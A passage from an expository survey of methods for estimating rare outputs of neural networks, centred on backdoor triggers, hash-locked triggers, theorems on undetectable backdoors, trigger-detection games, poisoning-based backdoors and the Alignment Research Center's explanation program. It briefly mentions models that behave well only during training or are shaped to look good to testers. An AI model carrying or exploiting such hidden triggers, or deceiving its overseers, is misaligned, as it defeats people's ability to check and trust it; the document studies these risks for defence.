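| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Using exact covariances only triples the estimate. The trigger affects all six flags at once, so most of its effect is in the sixth cumulant. A network with 1,000 flags has about 10¹⁵ groups of six, too many to track a sixth cumulant for each.

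It takes much less work to track the common cause. If someone points out that one pattern turns on all six flags, we can condition on whether the pattern is present:

P(harmful output) ≈ 10⁻⁵ × 1 + 0.99999 × 0.00999⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

However, we need to know about every link. If we know only that the pattern turns on five of the flags, we still multiply by 0.01 for the sixth and estimate 10⁻⁷. If we know about only three, we estimate about 10⁻¹¹.

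A wrong estimate can also mislead anyone who trains the model to lower the estimate. If training made each flag ten times rarer but left the trigger unchanged, the default estimate would fall to 10⁻¹⁸ and the true probability would still be 10⁻⁵.

The default estimate can still help find the danger. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until its input shows that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing documents from 2032, but they can randomize details such as the president's name. An algorithm that reads the weights might then find three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine that the bad output would follow if all three fired, even if it could not identify the inputs that make them fire. Similarly, the default estimate for the six flags is far too low, but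 calculating it requires identifying the combination of flags that causes the harm.

### A lock made from a hash

With the six flags, someone who studies the wiring might find the link to the trigger, but a hash function can hide the trigger even when every wire is visible.

Suppose a circuit takes a 64-bit input, computes a 256-bit hash of it, and fires if the hash equals a value stored in the circuit. If we treat the bits of the hash as independent and fair, as in the SHA-256 estimate, the chance of firing is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Whether this is a good estimate depends on where the stored value came from.

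| Source of the stored value | Chance that any input makes the circuit fire | Average fraction of inputs that do |
|---|---|---|
| 256 random bits | About 2⁻¹⁹² | 2⁻²⁵⁶ |
| The hash of a real input | 1 | At least 2⁻⁶⁴ |

For a random stored value, the default estimate is right on average, although almost none of these circuits ever fire. If someone made the value by hashing a real input, the default estimate is too low by a factor of at least 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷).

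The two circuits differ only in a stored number that looks random in both. If the hash function is secure, we can't tell them apart much faster than by trying inputs. At a billion inputs a second, trying all of them would take about 585 years, and each extra input bit would double the time.

We could allow for a planted value by guessing how likely it is that someone planted one. If we put the chance at one in a billion, the estimate rises to about 2⁻⁹⁴. But the estimate then depends almost entirely on what we suspect about the circuit's origin.

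Anyone who knows the triggering input can correct the estimate by revealing it. We run the circuit once on that input, see it fire, and raise the estimate to 2⁻⁶⁴. The input serves as an argument that is only 64 bits long and easy to check, but very hard to find.

Hilton suggests studying such a trigger by defining a distribution as "the inputs that hash to this value", which we can do even if we can't produce one of them. An estimator that accepted this definition as input could presume that the comparison succeeds and estimate what the model would do next.

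### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) measured how well several methods estimate the probabilities of rare events in three small trained transformers. The transformers had one, two and four layers, and no planted triggers. The rare event was a chosen token getting the highest logit out of 48,262 possible tokens.

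The inputs came from eight distributions, and in each one every token was drawn independently. One distribution produced hexadecimal characters, and three produced pieces of Python code. The other four produced capital letters, English words, Spanish words, and prompts such as "A for American R for Return".

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. For each distribution, they then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each method about 65,000 model runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

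Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. For example, if the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, that input gets a weight of 1/1,000 each time it appears.

The other two use *activation extrapolation*. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal signals or logits, and use that distribution to estimate the probability of values too rare to appear in the sample.

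| Method | How it works | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) | Favors tokens that tend to raise the target's logit | Draws each token independently from the new distribution |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) | Takes a random walk through inputs, favoring those with a high target logit | Allows tokens in the new distribution to depend on each other |
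| Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) | Splits each final activation in two and recombines parts from different inputs | Treats the two parts as independent |
| Gaussian logit difference (GLD) | Models the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit | Treats the gap as following a bell curve |

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions. The first row is the best constant guess, which does about as well as ordinary sampling here.

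| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average, but the results varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, for example, MHIS scored 0.55 on the "A for American" prompts and 2.30 on capitalized Python tokens.

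### What independence costs each method

Presuming independence makes ITGIS's search less efficient but doesn't bias its estimate, because the weights correct for whatever distribution ITGIS samples from. For example, if the target appears only when the last two tokens match, changing the frequency of each token separately can't concentrate the search on matching pairs, so ITGIS may need many more runs. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models have more interactions of this kind, which would explain why MHIS overtook ITGIS on them.

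QLD computes its estimate by treating two parts of each activation as independent. It pairs each first part with every second part, turning n activations into n² combinations, so it can estimate much smaller probabilities than ordinary sampling can. If the parts are not independent, many of these combinations could never occur, and extra runs don't correct the error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved for a while, then leveled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting it.

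Recombination can badly underestimate how often a planted trigger fires. Suppose we split the six flags into two groups of three. The trigger turns on both groups together in 1 input in 100,000, but recombining groups from different inputs breaks that link, so the estimate settles at about 10⁻¹⁰ however many inputs we run. QLD chooses two parts that are uncorrelated, but that would not solve the problem because there is hardly any correlation to remove. The correlation between the number of flags on in each group is only 0.003.

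Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, so it would almost certainly return zero for the hash lock. Wu and Hilton point out that it would also fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, even though presuming independence gives a good estimate for that model. The hash lock shows that this estimate is good only if nobody chose the target hash by hashing a real input.

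### Later tests on language models

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates for those tokens were usually too high.

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a loss that accepts zeros, and added a new method that breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be the product of nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance given that the previous one has occurred. Multiplying *conditional* probabilities like these is exact and doesn't require the stages to be independent. But the method still presumes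 independence, because it draws internal signals from a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method. QLD's tendency to overestimate is a useful safety margin on these models, but we can't rely on it for a planted trigger, since recombining the six flags gave an estimate about 80,000 times too low.

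The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

Importance sampling can also work on full responses from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. They sampled responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted them to match the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But the method only varies the response to a fixed query, so it would not reveal a trigger that appears only in other queries.

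### Rare events in random networks

Cumulant propagation does much better on rare events in random networks. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, replacing the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

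Sampling with that many runs is unreliable for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need more than six million runs to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation beat sampling and the other methods tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

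This result doesn't extend to planted triggers because every weight in the test was random. Random weights make it safe to ignore most higher cumulants, but a planted trigger makes a few parts act together on a tiny fraction of inputs. For the six flags, even the exact cumulants up to third order gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 8,000 times too low.

Like the accuracy theorem for this method, the test also measured only the average error over random networks.

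### Theorems about undetectable triggers

In some cases, no efficient method can detect whether a network has a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details.

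| What the bank can examine | Which classifiers the result covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of its choice | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks trained with a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random graph |

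In the first case, nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In the other two, the company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers it uses, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one.

These theorems also limit estimators. If an efficient estimator regularly gave different answers for honest and altered networks, we could use it to tell the networks apart, which the theorems rule out. Any efficient estimator must therefore give almost the same answers for both, even if the true values differ.

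The results for a bank that can see the weights cover only particular training methods. They also assume that the company controls the random numbers, so the bank could protect itself by supplying those numbers or checking how the company generated them. The bank could also add random noise to each input before classifying it. This can work if the bank knows how much the trigger can alter an input, but a company that knows about the noise can design the trigger to work despite it. All three assumptions are widely believed but unproved, and a proof of any of them would also show that P does not equal NP.

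Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this work to deeper networks. Their altered and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart. The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
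- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The secret here, known only to the network's trainer, is a change that barely affects the output when added to any input, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. It doesn't trigger an output of the attacker's choice. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find one without the secret. The altered network therefore has no unusual structure for an estimator to find.

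Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 lattice-based result has a weakness, because people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

### Detecting a trigger when it is used

A defender may have an easier task if they only have to recognize the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

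1. The attacker chooses a function with outputs 0 and 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the wrong output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

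The defender sees a full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions the attacker can use. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not if ε is larger than that.

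The defender can win by predicting the function's output on the suspicious input from its outputs on random inputs. If ε is small, most sets of random inputs contain none where the altered function differs from the original, so the defender can use them to predict the original's output. The defender repeats this with new sets and flags the input if the function's actual output differs from the majority prediction. If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, each prediction can use about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

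This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But for circuits in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof of this limit assumes that one-way functions exist and that two equivalent circuits can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart.

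They note that the defender in this proof could easily detect the trigger if it had the secret key used to build the original function. They therefore suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

They are also cautious about applying the game to AI systems that learn to behave well only while they are being trained. In that case, nobody would have chosen the trigger at random. A defense based on learning may also fail, since a similar learning process would have produced the bad behavior.

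### Unlikely paths and ordinary gates

For some functions, the defender can find the trigger by checking how the function reaches its output. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, so if a tree has 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million goes that deep.

Suppose an altered decision tree differs from the original on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. The leaves that the trigger input reaches in the two trees must have depths that add up to at least 60. Otherwise, more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs would reach both leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. A random trigger almost never reaches a depth of 30 in the original tree, so it must do so in the altered one. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is unusually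 deep. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works for trees of polynomial size when all inputs are equally likely.

We might hope to do the same for circuits by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. The version with four input bits is

((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

where x₄x₂ means x₄ AND x₂. This formula agrees with the much simpler x₄x₃ on every input except (1, 1, 1, 0).

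With n bits, the longer formula still disagrees with a two-bit AND on only one input, the trigger. But every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate's inputs are unusual on the trigger. The default estimate for the whole formula doesn't reveal the trigger either, because for large n it is 0.20, while the true probability of a 1 is 0.25 + 2⁻ⁿ. Nearly all the error comes from the repeated variables, and correcting the estimate to 0.25 would still miss the 2⁻ⁿ that the trigger adds.

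We can expose the trigger by rewriting the formula as x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ OR xₙxₙ₋₁. The part before the OR is 1 with probability only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, so its value is noticeably unusual when the trigger sets it to 1. A defense for formulas may therefore have to rewrite them first.

### Removing or reconstructing a trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that we can sometimes remove a trigger's effect without detecting the trigger. The methods use only the model's outputs but require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern.

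For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is the XOR of certain bits of x. For any list of bits r, f(x) equals f(x XOR r) XOR f(r). If we choose r at random, each of x XOR r and r is a random input on its own, even if x is the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, its answers on both are right at least 98% of the time, and XORing them then gives f(x). Repeating this with new values of r and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 methods cover correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions of the input. Most practical tasks have no known pattern of this kind.

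Whether a defender can reconstruct a trigger also depends on how the attacker plants it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure to reconstruct the rule that defines them. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

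Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction succeeded together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and neither did better than chance when it depended on a secret believed to be hard to learn.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design poisoned inputs around a secret. It also assumes the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger. For the six flags, collecting 100 examples by sampling random inputs would take about ten million runs, far more than we would need to notice the harmful output.

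## Finding the missed structure, and whether it can always be found

In the hash lock example, knowing the triggering input would correct the estimate immediately, but finding that input could take centuries. Repairing a bad default estimate therefore requires both that the structure behind the error has a short explanation and that someone can find it.

Paul Christiano, who now directs the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

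### Why a striking regularity should have a reason

Mathematicians often believe statements they can't prove. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Timothy Gowers explains this by the general principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. His example is the digits of π. If 11% of them were 3s instead of 10%, the first million digits would contain about 110,000 3s, which is 33 standard errors too many. Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

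To judge whether something is an outrageous coincidence, we have to count the other coincidences we might have noticed. Hilton suggests counting them by the number of bits needed to specify each one. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% probability, we should expect about ten to occur by chance, but a one-in-a-billion event among the same 1,024 would need an explanation.

The Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case for the principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If we treat the 190 pairs of rows in a 20 × 20 table as independent, we expect about 10⁻²³ Hadamard matrices of that size, yet some exist. A construction based on the prime number 19 explains why, and similar constructions explain many other sizes. But by 2025, researchers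 at the center had looked for a simple reason to expect a Hadamard matrix at every size divisible by 4 without finding one.

Anyone who accepts the principle must conclude that either the conjecture fails for some size or a simple reason has yet to be found. Christiano supports the second possibility by arguing that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising computation well enough for their estimates to roughly agree with the results. This record may overstate how often people succeed, since they tend to keep studying the phenomena they can make sense of.

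### A conjecture about reversible circuits

A principle that doesn't define "coincidence" or "reason" is hard to test, so Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in 2025, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*.

It concerns *reversible* circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

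For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If their outputs are like random strings, about a million of those should end in 20 zeros too, and the chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10^(−455,000). Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of small random gates, and there are at most about 10^(70,000) of these at this size. By Hilton's standard, we should not expect any of them to have this property by chance.

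Some do have it, for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture states that a fast program, called a verifier, can recognize such reasons. The verifier reads the circuit and a string of advice, and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept.
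- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice can be much weaker than a proof. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does rises from e^(−2ⁿ) to about 37%. The verifier has to accept this observation as advice, although most such circuits lack the property.

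If the second condition applied to every circuit without the property, the advice would have to be a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked property, there is a short proof that none does.

Neyman first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. This didn't work because many deep random circuits give the same output on every input. A verifier could also have accepted after a few test runs without reading any advice. In the final version, test runs don't help much, because only about one in 2ⁿ relevant inputs would show that a typical circuit lacks the property.

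The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with the property had very obvious structure that explained it, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those would also refute the original.

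Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they may not be enough to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Even if the conjecture is true, it might be disappointing, since the verifier could rely on advice that doesn't describe any structure. If the conjecture is false, the center might stop believing that neural networks have explanations of the kind it wants.

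### Wide networks as a test case

Reversible circuits have little in common with neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that behave as randomly as these circuits do. They fixed two inputs, drew a network's weights at random, and calculated the correlation between the two outputs.

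The result depends on the nonlinear function. The table applies their formula to very wide networks and two inputs with a correlation of 0.5.

| Function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With an ordinary ReLU, the correlation climbs toward 1, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting 0.40, the ReLU's average output on a standard normal input, makes the correlation fall toward 0. Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation for wide networks to show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on a standard normal input. Tanh also meets this condition.

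They then restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs of +1 or −1, n neurons per layer and n outputs, where the coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. But this coincidence isn't rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so presuming independence gives about 37% of random networks the property. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. Defining the coincidence over only half the outputs would fix this, because its probability under the same presumption would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

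Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. They note an advantage of reversible circuits, whose outputs have exponentially little dependence on each other. For the networks, they could show only that the dependence shrinks polynomially as the width grows.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The conjecture is about yes-or-no questions, but the center mainly wants numerical estimates. Since 2025 it has pursued a goal that it calls the *matching sampling principle*. As Eric Neyman's 2025 post explains, the principle covers any neural network design. For every choice of weights, there should be an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights, and a single estimator for that design should be able to use it. For any number N:

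- The estimator takes about as long as N runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with N runs, which is the variance of one run divided by N.
- It is mechanistic.

The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In practice, it applies the earlier rule that an estimator should never assume unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

The principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average output. To close it, the center splits the input into a context and a random part. Someone writes the explanation before seeing the context, and the estimator must predict the average output for a context drawn at random. If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average, which is far too many for the explanation to list.

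The earlier circuit, which has 100 input bits but depends on only ten, shows why an explanation is necessary. If its outputs in the 1,024 distinct cases are like coin tosses, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Runs | Mechanistic, told that ten bits matter | Mechanistic, not told | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | – |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
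| 1,024 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

An estimator given the information about the ten bits checks as many of the 1,024 cases as it can and estimates the rest as 1/2. An estimator without that information corrects only one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs with each run, so sampling eventually does better. The explanation doesn't have to include the circuit's actual average of 49%, because that figure is accidental and the estimator can compute it.

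An explanation of a network might have to be much longer than its weights. The center replies that an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. A counting argument supports part of this. A network that takes a million bits to write down is one of at most 2^(1,000,000), so even the best selection can't make it much more surprising than a million coin tosses all landing heads. But this limits only how surprising the network can be, and the reason for the surprise could still take far more than a million bits to state.

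The principle is also ambitious, because the "network" can be a general-purpose computer whose weights are a program. A single estimator would have to work for every program that stops within a fixed number of steps, given the right explanation. Neyman's post shows that such an estimator would solve the problem for every other design too.

Hilton and colleagues found a mechanistic estimator that beats sampling, even in the worst case, at estimating the covariance of the output of a chain of linear steps.

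### Building the explanation during training

Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so the center proposes building it while the network is being trained. In this "train and explain" version of the principle, one program trains the network while another monitors every step and writes the explanation. The explaining program has to work within the same limits on time and memory as the training program. If it takes equally long, the total computing time doubles, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

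The center's best guess is that the explanation should be a kind of compression. If a network has structure that would mislead an estimator, perhaps a shorter program can quickly rebuild its weights. The estimator could check this by running the program, then analyze it instead of the weights. If the program can't be compressed further, it might be safe to treat it as random.

Short programs can be slow, however. A personal account from the Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed can reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the training. The account suggests using a series of programs as the explanation, each longer and faster than the last.

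A network that begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights shows a limit of compression. Suppose a developer tries random lists of weights until the SHA-256 hash of one begins with 20 zero bits, which takes about a million attempts. The network computes this hash, and the zeros change what it does next. Anyone can compute the hash too, but knowing about the zeros doesn't help us rebuild the weights quickly. We could describe the weights by the developer's random seed, but we would then have to repeat the search. A useful explanation would have to describe the hash as well as the weights.

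### Scrambled programs

Scrambling is a more serious problem for anyone who has only the finished network. An adversary could probably use what cryptographers call *indistinguishability obfuscation* to make the weights hopeless to analyze.

But a scrambled program can still have a short explanation. If someone scrambles a simple program and tells us the original and the random seed, we can scramble the original again with the same seed, confirm that the result matches, and make our estimate from the original. Without that information, we may have no better option than to run the scrambled program on samples. The undetectable triggers in the previous section are similar, because the person who planted one could easily explain it.

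This is why the center wants to watch training. Whenever the network learns a fact, the explanation would record it before later steps could obscure it. The plan therefore requires access from the first step of training. A company that starts from a model it trained years earlier can't provide that access and might have to train a new one from scratch.

The other objection is that finding the structure may take too much computation. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations could use all its computing time rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. The center replies that the explanation should cover only what training built into the network, and that the estimator can work out the remaining details with its own computing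 time. This makes the goal clearer, but the center has not shown that a program can achieve it on a network of practical size.

### Two layers, one of them trained

The center's first serious attempt at a trained network used one with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and only the weights that combine its neurons into one output are trained.

Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail on such a network, so the center writes the network's output before a final nonlinear step as a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation lists the polynomial's coefficients, which the center believes a program could learn while the network trains. The estimator then has to turn the coefficients into cumulants, each of which is an infinite sum.

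The list of coefficients fits only if the hidden layer is wide enough. With 100 inputs, there are 171,700 coefficients of degree 3 and about 4.4 million of degree 4, so the network needs roughly 46,000 hidden neurons to have as many weights as there are coefficients.

By late 2025 the center had a way to supply the coefficients but only a partial method for the sums. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator can approximate the sums by brute force in the time allowed. For narrower layers, it needs a quick way to identify terms too small to matter. The center reported no accuracy measurements, and Neyman thought the method might be slower than sampling in practice.

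### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The center has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. It aims to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
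|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

The smallest network gives each of the two positions a score. The difference between the scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six wedge-shaped regions. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer would always be right if two coefficients were exactly equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in thin slivers that contain about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match this estimate.

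The center also measures, in bits, how much of the result is still surprising, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons of coefficients in the four safe regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. These total 40 bits, which is plausibly how much selection the training applied, so the center considers this network fully understood.

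Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, the center used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

For the network with 432 weights, the researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with a recent one left out. They used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the researchers did not track how their approximation errors add up.

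Sampling sets a high standard here. One run of this network takes about 3,000 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about three million and measure its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The center would consider matching this with a mechanistic estimate a major breakthrough, and invites others to try. To check that a method didn't succeed by luck, the center suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network. In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still described matching sampling on such models as surprisingly difficult.

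These results are the strongest reason to doubt that anyone can find explanations with reasonable effort. They are weaker evidence against the plan to watch training, since the researchers analyzed the finished networks largely by hand.

### Facts that come from the data

Networks trained on lists of random numbers also avoid the problem of deciding which facts about the data we can take as given when we explain a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way, and nothing in the weights explains why they did, so we have to take some facts like this as given. But if we also took "the model behaves well when asked" as given, we would be assuming what the center wants to check.

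The center's answer is to learn about the data from samples but analyze the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers. The world's data poses that risk only if someone has poisoned it. The facts learned about the data should also be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, while a claim about how a model behaves in every situation is about as complicated as the model.

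This division can make better use of the samples. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and we want to estimate how often it exceeds 2. If the true mean is 0, counting how many of T samples exceed 2 gives a squared error of about 0.022/T. Estimating the mean from the same samples and calculating the probability from it gives about 0.003/T.

Real text has no such formula, and the center has spent little time on this part of the plan. The center's most ambitious goals include handling real data, and Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving them before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
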